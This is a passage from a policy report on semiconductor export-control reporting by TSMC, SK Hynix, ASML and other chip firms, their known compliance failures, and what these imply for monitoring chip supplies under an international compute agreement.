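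The rule also requires information about who uses the chips, which TSMC and SK Hynix do not have. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, a cluster far too small for satellites to spot reliably. The exporter must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks for Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre will not supply these records, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is forbidden.

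In the five newly controlled countries, exporters can avoid the licence requirement if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return they must file monthly reports under a new section, 743.10. These contain some of the information missing from TSMC's quarterly reports:

| | Quarterly report (743.9) | Monthly report (743.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | The foundry | Whoever exports or transfers the goods |
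| What it covers | Data-centre-class chips made for authorized designers | Controlled AI chips and systems going to American-owned recipients in five countries |
| Companies named | The designer, and the foundry itself | All parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents |
| Product | Designer, product names, model number if known | Export classification, product name, stock number, processing performance |
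| Quantity | Number sold to the designer that quarter | Quantity and date of each transaction |
| Destination | No separate field | Ultimate destination and any additional end users |
| Deadline | 30 days after the quarter | First business day of the next month |

Together, the quarterly report from the factory and the monthly report that follows the chip to its user would come fairly close to what a treaty body needs, but they cover different chips. TSMC would file a monthly report only if it shipped the goods to one of the five countries itself. The usual filer would be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. A chip that Nvidia sells to an American company in Malaysia appears in a monthly report but, because Nvidia is an approved designer, not in a quarterly one.

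### TSMC's reported hold on shipments

Two news reports of TSMC stopping shipments appeared within days. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, cited two unnamed people who said TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied a halt, saying it was aware of the new rules and would comply with regulations where applicable.

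Nikkei Asia reported a wider and apparently more temporary hold. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which relayed Nikkei's account, TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. Nikkei's unnamed source expected delays for many chip developers, especially start-ups in Asia. The Vanguard USA (2026) noted that the article did not include the number of shipments, the length of the hold or a statement from TSMC.

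Both accounts could be true, since TSMC may be reviewing every customer that the new rule might affect and refusing only those that turn out to need a licence. Tom's Hardware inaccurately described the November rule as extending the controls to 16- and 14-nanometre chips. Since January 2025, foundries had already been presuming that such chips were controlled. Under the November rule, designers in the listed countries could no longer rely on a small transistor count to avoid the controls.

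Korean companies have a similar problem. Lee (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported fears that narrowing the packaging route would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms, which had used it to quickly process orders from chip designers in third countries. The article said the United States wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in those countries.

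If the reports about TSMC are right, the company can sort its customers by location and ownership and act on that very quickly when Washington requires it. The reports are weaker evidence of what TSMC would disclose, because it can refuse an order without revealing anything about the customer's output. But to apply the rule, TSMC would have to collect ownership information, which an agreement's inspectors would ask for first.

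### A quota that depends on company certifications

American rules also contain something close to a numerical limit on chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell China certain AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that BIS would almost certainly have refused to license before. BIS now considers these applications case by case if the applicant meets a list of conditions.

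The Federal Register text limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must run strict know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Another condition requires the licence applicant to certify that production for China will not take up global foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. The applicant would normally be the designer or another exporter, and it knows only its own orders at TSMC. Only TSMC knows what everyone else has ordered, which determines whether a wafer slot would otherwise have gone to an American user. A designer might ask TSMC for an assurance, or it might certify on the basis of its own plans and risk being asked for proof it doesn't have.

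This is a useful precedent for a compute agreement because the United States already uses company figures to enforce a ratio between two countries' chip supplies. But the 50 percent limit depends on an accurate count of the chips that stayed in the United States, and a chip sold to an American buyer can later be smuggled abroad. If BIS did not discover the smuggling, the chip would still count toward the US total and raise the number that the seller could legally send to China. An agreement with national quotas would need to confirm where chips were installed before basing its calculations on sales.

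### What ASML files in The Hague

ASML's most important filings go to the Dutch government. The company applies for export licences through the customs service, and the foreign ministry decides whether to grant them. EUV machines fall under the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods, which are civilian products with possible military uses. A national Dutch rule has covered the advanced DUV models since September 2023. In a licence application, the company identifies the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and governments commonly also require a signed statement from the end user.

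Washington used to receive some of ASML's export licence applications. In October 2023 the United States began to require licences for two somewhat older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, for shipment to certain Chinese plants. The Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing in September 2024, and ASML announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington. When American officials wanted to know where ASML's machines were in 2026, ASML sent them a document in response to an accusation. American licence files could not have given them a complete list of the machines' locations.

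The Dutch government could probably assemble most of a list of where ASML's machines have gone. Its controls apply to exports, so a machine sent to a chip plant elsewhere in the European Union, such as Intel's in Ireland, normally needs no licence. Exporters can sell EUV machines to the United States and Japan under a general EU authorisation, without applying separately for each machine, but they cannot use it for sales to Taiwan and South Korea. European law requires exporters to keep records of exports for at least five years, including the end user where known, and to produce them if the authorities ask. A Dutch official could therefore use existing powers to ask ASML for the missing entries, at least for recent exports.

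A licence file records a machine's intended destination and isn't automatically updated when the owner moves the machine, takes it out of service or sells it for parts. ASML has that information in its maintenance records, but the ordinary licensing system does not generally require it to send them to the Dutch government. Where spare parts or software need export licences, the applications would reveal some later activity. For a compute agreement, the Dutch government might start with its licence files and require ASML to report the machines' locations every year.

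### SK Hynix reports less about its memory

HBM has its own American export classification, 3A090.c. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), SK Hynix generally needs an American licence to send HBM stacks to China, even though it makes them in South Korea. In applying for a licence, SK Hynix would tell BIS the proposed Chinese buyer and the quantity.

However, most of SK Hynix's HBM goes into accelerators for approved designers such as Nvidia. The stacks go to packaging plants in Taiwan, and those sales do not need the same licence. Section 743.9 covers logic chips, not HBM, and the new data-centre control also leaves out separately classified HBM. BIS therefore seems to have no regular report of how many HBM stacks SK Hynix makes or who buys them.

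The South Korean government receives customs declarations that list the exported goods, their value, the quantity and the foreign buyer. These would be a reasonable start for estimating HBM shipments to Taiwan, but customs categories are broader than a single product, and inspectors would need the number of stacks for each accelerator. South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods, but its list largely follows those that groups of exporting countries agree on. The American HBM controls did not come from those lists, and South Korea did not adopt a matching rule when the United States introduced them.

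Seoul has stronger powers over technology. South Korean law treats advanced memory design and manufacturing as "national core technology", and companies must get approval or notify the government before transferring it abroad. The government can therefore learn about a plan to move a production process to a foreign plant. It would learn much less from this law about how many finished memory stacks SK Hynix sold to Nvidia.

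An agreement would have to create the memory report almost from scratch. If South Korea issued a regulation modelled on section 743.9, SK Hynix and Samsung would have to list each buyer, the type of HBM, the number of stacks and, ideally, the accelerator they were for. The United States would need a similar regulation for Micron.

### Washington's view into Korean plants in China

SK Hynix tells Washington more about its factories in China. It makes conventional memory in Wuxi and owns a flash-memory plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. All three plants need American chipmaking equipment, so the US export controls of October 2022 threatened the companies' ability to replace and upgrade machines there.

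The US government first gave the companies a one-year exemption. In 2023 it made both Korean groups "validated end users", a status that let suppliers ship approved equipment to named plants without a separate licence for each shipment. Validated end users must keep records and accept on-site reviews by American officials, and exporters using the authorisation must file annual reports. BIS modelled the application process for the approved-designer list on this programme.

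BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the status at the end of that year. The companies then received annual licences covering 2026, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing went through the same change. An annual application has to describe what the plant wants to import, which gives American officials a yearly look at planned capacity in some of China's largest foreign-owned chip factories. None of those plants makes TSMC's most advanced AI processors, so the information would do little to help count accelerators.

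How Washington got this information may be more useful to an agreement than the information itself. The Korean companies accepted US oversight of their factories in China because they would otherwise have lost access to equipment. South Korea was not the main recipient of the information, and China was not the approving authority.

### What Taiwan receives

Judging by published rules, Taiwan gets less routine information about TSMC's customers than the United States does. TSMC files customs declarations when chips leave the island. It needs a Taiwanese permit to export strategic high-tech goods that are on the government's control list or going to restricted buyers. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations, so exporters need permission to send them controlled goods.

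Section 743.9 requires a vetting form and running quarterly totals for each authorized designer. Taiwan appears to have no equivalent report. A customs declaration would show an overseas buyer and a shipment, and a permit application would explain a particular sale, but neither contains the vetting form or the totals.

American rules also cover sales within Taiwan. TSMC might sell a wafer to a Taiwanese designer and deliver it to a packaging company a few miles away. The wafer doesn't cross a border, so there is no Taiwanese export declaration. But BIS treats the delivery as an "in-country transfer", and if the designer is authorized and the chip is controlled, TSMC has to report it to the US government.

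The Taiwanese state owns about 6 percent of TSMC through a development fund and has a representative on the board. The seat gives the government influence and general knowledge of the business, but it is not a legal channel for customer records, and a director who passed them on could breach a duty to the company.

Under the published rules, the fullest regular account of TSMC's less familiar customers goes to the US government. Section 743.9 requires TSMC to email it to BIS, with no provision for a copy to Taipei. Taiwan's government could ask for more, and it may already know more through private contacts. If it wanted to build its own register for a compute agreement, it could begin by requiring a copy of that account, and then ask for the approved designers that Washington lets TSMC leave out.

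## How well have they followed export controls, and who caught the failures?

In 2024 a Canadian laboratory took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found that TSMC had made the silicon inside. This was TSMC's worst known failure under export controls, and a few months later the company started filing quarterly reports with Washington. A compute agreement would face the same problem, since it would also depend on companies noticing when a buyer is a front for someone else.

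TSMC says it didn't know who the chips were for, but the American toolmaker Applied Materials knew who its customer was and shipped through South Korea to avoid needing a licence. Much of what American politicians object to is equipment makers' legal sales of machines to China, which are worth billions of dollars.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. But TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which sells cryptocurrency-mining equipment. Dies that TSMC made for Sophgo ended up as the computing part of Huawei's Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI processor from a Chinese company.

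TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart electronic products to study them, discovered this when it opened a 910B. It told TSMC before publishing anything, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to an anonymous source quoted by The Japan Times (2024). TSMC confirmed on 23 October 2024 that it had notified the US government (Taipei Times, 2024). It also informed Taiwan's government, according to the trade news site Evertiq.

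Li gives TSMC more credit in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, writing that the company went to the US authorities after it received a suspicious order for something resembling the Huawei processor. Both accounts could be true, since a warning from TechInsights would have given TSMC a reason to look through its orders. Either way, Huawei already had TSMC's dies in a finished product.

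TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, and sent TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The US government evidently did not accept Sophgo's account, because it put the company on the Entity List in January 2025.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated that TSMC had made almost 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they probably went to Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025). Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so 3 million would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs if none were spoiled. By comparison, the US government expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips within China in 2025. Heim's figure is an outsider's estimate. TSMC must know the real number but has not published it.

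A possible fine provides a rough check on the estimate of 3 million dies. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a maximum of $1 billion implies sales of about $500 million, or around $170 per die. That is a believable price for a large die on the process TSMC used. But the two figures may not be independent, since whoever estimated the fine may have started from a similar number of dies.

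At the time, the US government had taken no public action. It normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. TSMC's spokeswoman, Nina Kao, said that TSMC was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS has not announced any charge or penalty against TSMC since. It can't have fined TSMC more than $252 million before February 2026, because that month it described a $252 million penalty as its second-highest ever, behind the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. BIS may still be investigating, or it may have dropped the case without announcing it.

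Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot tell from a design who first developed it. But it argues that this order should have raised alarms at TSMC, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is expensive to develop and the customer was an obscure affiliate of a mining-equipment company. TSMC also had an older Huawei design for comparison, since it had made the original Ascend 910 before the 2020 restrictions, although its contracts may have limited what its engineers could do with customers' files.

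TSMC has become more careful since then. In early 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after its own investigation raised export control concerns. Its guidance after the November 2026 rules calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

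If TSMC's output had been counted under an agreement in those years, the total would probably have been right but the listed customer wrong, because TSMC had no reason to hide wafers it thought were legitimate.

### SK Hynix's memory in a Huawei phone

After Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, TechInsights took one apart for Bloomberg and found working memory and flash storage from SK Hynix, neither of which is HBM. The phone's main processor drew more attention because SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process, and the US government opened an investigation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government extends investigation into Applied Materials for alleged China sanction breach*.

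SK Hynix responded that it had stopped doing business with Huawei once the American restrictions came in. It began an investigation and said it had told BIS. Neither the company nor BIS has publicly explained how Huawei got the memory, and BIS has announced no penalty.

Huawei might have stockpiled the chips before the restrictions began or bought them from a distributor later. Phone memory is a mass-market product that passes through many hands, so SK Hynix could have followed every rule and still not known where these chips were going. The case is weak evidence against SK Hynix, but it confirms that the company doesn't know where its chips go after the first sale.

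A later discovery matters more for AI. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found older-generation HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C processor. The samples also contained TSMC dies. Until the end of 2024 companies could still sell older HBM to Chinese buyers other than Huawei, so Huawei could have got the memory through a Chinese company that bought it legally. SK Hynix again said that it had ended its dealings with Huawei.

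In both cases involving SK Hynix, the company answered questions after an outsider had bought the product and opened it. Nobody has reported that SK Hynix noticed missing memory before the outsiders did.

### What five toolmakers told Congress

The most detailed figures on sales to China come from an American congressional committee. In November 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to five makers of chipmaking equipment to ask for detailed information about their sales to China. The five companies, ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market.

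Lam missed agreed deadlines, and the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat criticised the company publicly (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research*, 2025). All five companies eventually cooperated. The committee gave each of them summaries of its findings and a chance to discuss them before publishing its report on 7 October 2025.

The sales disclosures that ASML and Tokyo Electron made to a committee of American legislators are one of the better precedents for a monitoring agent. Both are foreign companies, but they gave the committee enough detail to identify each company's 30 largest customers in China. The committee published mostly totals and kept the underlying documents. The most public delay in responding came from an American company.

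The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. China accounted for 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Some of the toolmakers told the committee that they had made up for lower spending by customers elsewhere in 2023 by shipping orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022.

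About 69 percent of the Chinese revenue, roughly $26 billion, came from companies whose main owner was the Chinese state. The total for sales to "restricted" companies depends on the date used. The committee counted a company as restricted if it or its parent appeared on any of three American government lists, only one of which imposes export controls.

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American companies together sold $786 million. The total was about $5 billion, or 13 percent of the five companies' Chinese revenue. The committee also counted sales to any company that had become restricted by February 2025. On that basis, restricted companies provided 45 percent of four toolmakers' Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. The committee left out Applied Materials because its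 figures were not comparable. The 45 percent figure includes many sales to companies that were unrestricted at the time, because several large buyers went onto the Entity List only in December 2024.

The committee wrote that it had not looked for illegal activity and was not claiming that any of the five companies had broken American, Dutch or Japanese law. Each company told the committee that it complied with the controls or had adequate procedures to ensure compliance. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, a copy of a Reuters story, stated that Chinese buyers made the purchases without breaking the law. That is probably true of most of the $38 billion, but the committee did not establish it.

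The US government also approved some of the sales to restricted companies. One toolmaker made 196 applications between 2021 and 2024 to send equipment to SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or sent back without a decision. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and denied five. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly didn't need to apply to the US government, because Dutch and Japanese law governed their exports.

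ASML's sales show how a company can follow the rules while its customers work around them. After the Dutch licensing rule of 2023, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i, two of the DUV models it covered, fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the slightly older 1980i nearly tripled. ASML could legally sell the 1980i to most Chinese plants, even though it can help make 7-nanometre chips. In 2024, 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the more advanced DUV type, went to China, up from 26 percent in 2022. ASML told the committee that making 3- to 5-nanometre chips with its DUV machines would require other advanced equipment and would probably produce too many defective chips to be worthwhile.

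The committee also thought Lam "may have" redirected sales from restricted Chinese customers to substitutes. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Lam's Chinese revenue from companies already on a restricted list fell from 29 to 7 percent. Over the same period, the share from companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent. Lam was therefore selling much more to companies that Washington had not yet listed. But the new buyers were building plants and would have needed tools anyway, so the figures do not prove that Lam redirected sales.

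The five companies gave the committee data based on different definitions and dates. Applied Materials counted the companies restricted by November 2024 and left out their affiliates, while the others used February 2025 and included affiliates. The five companies' financial years also differed, and the committee had to assume that their data was accurate. A treaty body could avoid the inconsistencies by sending every company the same form, with one list of customers and one set of dates, but it would need audits to check the data's accuracy.

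### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

Applied Materials, one of the five toolmakers, has since paid a very large penalty for selling SMIC ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It had sold SMIC 180 chipmaking tools for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, and SMIC considered Applied Materials its most important business partner in the industry.

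On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including ion implanters. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything under American export jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company had been planning for such restrictions since the spring. It planned to start building the machines in Massachusetts, send them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea for completion and testing, and ship them from there to China. The day after the letter, a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea".

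BIS counted 54 machines that reached SMIC this way between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two more attempts, worth about $126 million in total. Applied Materials argued that the work in South Korea changed the machines so much that they became foreign goods. BIS rejected this argument because production had started in the United States and the remaining parts had also come from there. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) explains that "substantial transformation" is a customs law concept that BIS does not accept for export controls.

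BIS's Boston office investigated the case with Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency. BIS announced the result in February 2026 without explaining what first made it suspicious (BIS 2026). There is no sign that the company reported itself.

Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows. It must also complete two audits of its compliance programme. BIS could bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to pay or meet the other terms. BIS said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company.

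Applied Materials had disclosed receiving grand jury subpoenas, but prosecutors did not bring criminal charges. The company said the Justice Department and the securities regulator had closed their own inquiries without action, Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters. It called the settlement the best outcome for its customers, employees and shareholders, according to Supply Chain Dive.

This is the clearest case of a company breaking the rules, although Applied Materials could argue that it had stayed just within them. The timing of the emails makes that argument hard to accept. The company started the new route because it expected to lose the old one, and sped it up as soon as BIS wrote to it.

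Applied Materials also filed more than 100 licence applications with BIS between 2020 and 2022 for shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries, including some to send ion implanters directly from Massachusetts. It worried that delays or refusals would lose it business to foreign competitors, so it used the Korean route while it waited. BIS therefore had extensive records of the relationship, but they omitted the 54 machines because the company had decided that the rules did not apply to them. An agreement that asked companies to report controlled goods would run the same risk if it let each company decide what counted as controlled.

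### Smaller cases, and one that is still open

Exyte, a German engineering company that helps build chip plants, caught its own mistake. Its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for suppliers within China to deliver more than 800 parts, worth about $2.8 million, to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. Staff knew SMIC would use them but did not realise American law required a licence for deliveries between two places in China, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Exyte investigated and disclosed the deliveries to BIS, which still fined it $1.5 million in January 2026. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) puts the maximum fine at over $5 million.

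Coastal, another supplier, made a similar mistake but did not find it. BIS asked about sales to two SMIC subsidiaries, and a senior executive replied that the company had not known the rules covered such ordinary goods, according to Kharon, which sells data on sanctions and export risks. Neither supplier makes chips, but both cases show that a company can know its buyer well and still miss a rule.

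The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, is unresolved. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments have not announced charges against Megaspeed.

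The Commerce and Justice departments had an interest in claiming that they had noticed early, because they issued their account while critics were accusing them of moving too slowly. Senator Maria Cantwell, for instance, complained that Commerce had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Even by the departments' own account, at least four months passed between the opening of the investigation and the request to Nvidia.

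Nvidia's role here is close to the one TSMC or SK Hynix might have under an agreement. It had sales records that investigators needed. Published accounts don't show whether it had its own doubts about Megaspeed before Commerce asked, and its "no sell" decision became public only through the government's statement.

### Who noticed first?

The table counts repeated findings about the same company and customer as one. It includes suspected breaches because they make up most of the cases involving advanced chips.

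| Case | Who noticed first | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's dies in Huawei accelerators | A laboratory | TSMC failed to notice who the real customer was |
| SK Hynix's memory in Huawei products | A laboratory | SK Hynix did not know where its memory had gone; a breach is unproven |
| Applied Materials' machines at SMIC | Probably the US government | The company broke the rules, knowing the buyer |
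| Exyte's deliveries to SMIC | The company | Staff did not know the rule |
| Coastal's sales to SMIC | The US government | The company did not know the rule |
| Nvidia chips at Megaspeed | The US government, by its own account | Unresolved |
| PowerAIR's orders at TSMC | The company | TSMC suspected a problem and ended the relationship |

Governments noticed three of the seven failures, laboratories noticed two, and the companies themselves noticed two. Rivals noticed none, as far as is publicly known. If Li's account of the TSMC case is correct, the companies noticed three and the laboratories one.

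The table leaves out the toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies because the House committee did not allege a breach. It also omits the unproven claim that an EUV machine reached China and the complaint that ASML broke an informal understanding with Washington in 2023.

Two companies caught something. Exyte found deliveries that had already happened, and TSMC cut off PowerAIR after the Sophgo scandal, before any outsider had publicly raised concerns about PowerAIR. TSMC's decision is some evidence that a company checks its customers more carefully after a scandal, though it involves only one customer. Neither company found chips or machines that a deceptive customer had already passed on.

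BIS can penalize companies for export control violations they didn't intend. It fined Exyte although it accepted that the company had misunderstood the rule, and TSMC could face a penalty for the Sophgo dies even if it was deceived. Intent matters more for a compute agreement, because mistakes and knowing violations call for different remedies. Better training or a clearer list of controlled goods would probably have prevented Exyte's mistake, but would not have stopped Applied Materials, whose trade specialists told senior executives what the September 2020 letter required on the day it arrived.

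### What seven cases cannot show

These seven cases are too few to show how often companies catch their own problems. If they were a random sample of all the problems that someone eventually noticed, and companies caught two of the seven, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the companies' true share would run from about 4 percent to 71 percent. The sample would be consistent with companies catching very few of these problems or most of them.

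The sample isn't random, either. Cases become public when a government announces a penalty or a journalist uncovers them. A company that turns down a suspicious customer usually has no reason to announce it, and most of what companies tell BIS about their own mistakes stays confidential, so companies have almost certainly detected more than two problems themselves. The count for rivals may also be too low, because a competitor who tips off an official would want to stay anonymous, and an official announcing the case would have no reason to mention the tip.

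The cases also don't show how many breaches went unnoticed. Almost 3 million dies left TSMC before the story became public, so a large diversion can go on for some time. There could be others of that size, or none. TSMC makes chips for hundreds of customers, and a handful of known bad orders among thousands could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on how many of the other orders also came from front companies.

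The laboratory cases depend heavily on what a laboratory can buy. TechInsights could get a Huawei phone in a shop and an accelerator from the market, but China has since blacklisted the firm, which could make Chinese products harder for it to get. Teardowns also show only that a part is present, not when its maker shipped it or through whom, as in the case of SK Hynix's phone memory. A laboratory has no product to buy and open if a Chinese company rents Nvidia's chips in a data centre abroad, or if SMIC installs a toolmaker's machine in its factory.

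## What do their confidentiality duties allow them to disclose?

A laboratory can take apart a chip that is on sale, but an agreement's monitors would need the chipmakers' own records to learn how many chips exist. Those records also contain other companies' secrets. TSMC's order records, for example, show what Nvidia and AMD expect to sell next year. In 2021 the US government asked chipmakers for this kind of information, including the names of their largest customers, and the big Asian chipmakers replied but left out the names.

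### What Washington asked for in 2021

In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage was stopping car factories, and American officials suspected that some companies were hoarding chips. On 24 September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published 26 questions in its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), with answers due by 8 November. Thirteen were for companies that design, make, package or distribute chips, and thirteen for companies that buy them.

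Producers had to give their annual sales from 2019 to 2021 by type of chip, manufacturing process and expected use. For the products with the longest order backlogs, Commerce asked for the past month's sales, the manufacturing and packaging locations, the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It also asked about stocks, delivery times, spare capacity and plans to expand.

If TSMC gave full answers of this kind about AI accelerators today, a treaty body would have much of the register it needs. But the 2021 form covers only the top three customers, so it would miss a small front company like Sophgo.

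The request was voluntary. A company could mark answers as confidential, explain the legal grounds, and file a public version without those answers. But Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had already said that if companies did not comply, "they'll leave me no choice", as Caixin's *TSMC Weighs Response to US Call for Supply Chain Disclosures* (2021) reported. She was referring to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the US government compel companies to provide information. It was uncertain how far an American order would apply to records kept in Taiwan or South Korea, but TSMC and SK Hynix both had American subsidiaries and depended on American customers.

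On the day of the deadline, Raimondo told Bloomberg that she had called the heads of all the major chip producers over the previous two weeks and that all of them had promised to comply. She also repeated the threat.

### What the companies sent

TSMC filed its response to Washington three days early. It submitted a public questionnaire and two restricted documents, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The public answers gave some 2019 and 2020 figures on how much different chip types contributed to production and revenue. They omitted inventories, the main bottlenecks and customers' names. TSMC said that its response contained no customer-specific information. That should apply to the restricted documents too, though outsiders can't check. Its general counsel, Sylvia Fang, had told reporters in October that TSMC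 "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021).

When the US Commerce Department requested data from chipmakers in 2021, Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to disclose customer information. SK Hynix said it had shared information in a way that protected its customers' trust, according to Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Both companies had discussed their answers with the department beforehand. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) reported that the department let companies group their figures into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing each client.

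According to Kim, Kim and Jung in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, Samsung left out its inventory volumes and marked its whole submission confidential, while SK Hynix made part of its submission public. SK Hynix reportedly listed its inventory by broad category of use instead of by product.

A few weeks earlier, a Commerce spokesperson had said SK Hynix planned to be very forthcoming, though Commerce and SK Hynix may have had different ideas of what that meant. A person briefed on the companies' plans told Reuters that memory makers had more to lose than foundries if data on inventories and prices leaked, because one memory design goes into many devices. A buyer who knew that SK Hynix had too much inventory could push for a lower price. Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, also quoted an analyst who saw geopolitical risk in giving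 Washington the names of Chinese customers.

HBM is less interchangeable than ordinary memory, but it has few buyers, so even a figure without a name attached might identify the customer.

Other companies disclosed less. Israel's Tower Semiconductor cited non-disclosure agreements, and the Taiwanese packaging company ASE left most of the public form blank. The carmakers Hyundai and Kia reportedly consulted the South Korean government and decided not to respond, although the shortage of car chips had prompted the request.

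### How Taipei, Seoul and Beijing's media reacted

Taiwan's economics ministry said in early October that the island's chipmakers would not hand over trade secrets without their customers' consent. The minister whose council oversees the state's TSMC shares gave legislators a similar assurance, according to Taiwan News. Opposition politicians still accused the government of being ready to give in to Washington, and an investor asked a court to stop TSMC from naming its customers to foreign governments.

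As the 2021 deadline arrived, Taiwan's economics minister, Wang Mei-hua, said her ministry would not intervene in the submissions and that it would not be appropriate for it to know what the companies had submitted, the Taipei Times reported. Taipei could change its position, but this is an awkward precedent for any agreement that relies on Taiwan's government to collect TSMC's data.

The South Korean government was much more involved. Officials met Samsung and SK Hynix several times and passed their questions on to Washington. The day before the deadline, eeNews Analog reported that the finance ministry said it had coordinated the level and content of the submissions with the United States. The industry minister then flew to Washington, where Kim and colleagues expected him to argue that the companies should not suffer for their limited answers. Seoul acted partly as the companies' negotiator,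 and it would probably do so again if a treaty body asked for HBM sales data.

Chinese state media reacted angrily. The broadcaster CGTN headlined its report *Top chip firms surrender to U.S. request in submitting data* (2021). An industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Chip data request latest instance of US hegemony, may hit legal snags* (2021) thought the request was almost certainly aimed at cornering Chinese technology companies. Other experts in the article suggested that Chinese companies could sue or use China's sanctions and data laws.

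Analysts interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC's compliance* were calmer. One said the filings posed little threat because TSMC had given a sales forecast that was already public. Another doubted that any Chinese state-owned institution was among TSMC's top three customers. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, was more concerned that Washington might start asking for sensitive information regularly, though he thought an industry backlash made this unlikely. A compute agreement would require regular reports of this kind. TSMC has been filing some since 2025, but only on less familiar chip designers.

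### What Commerce could still publish

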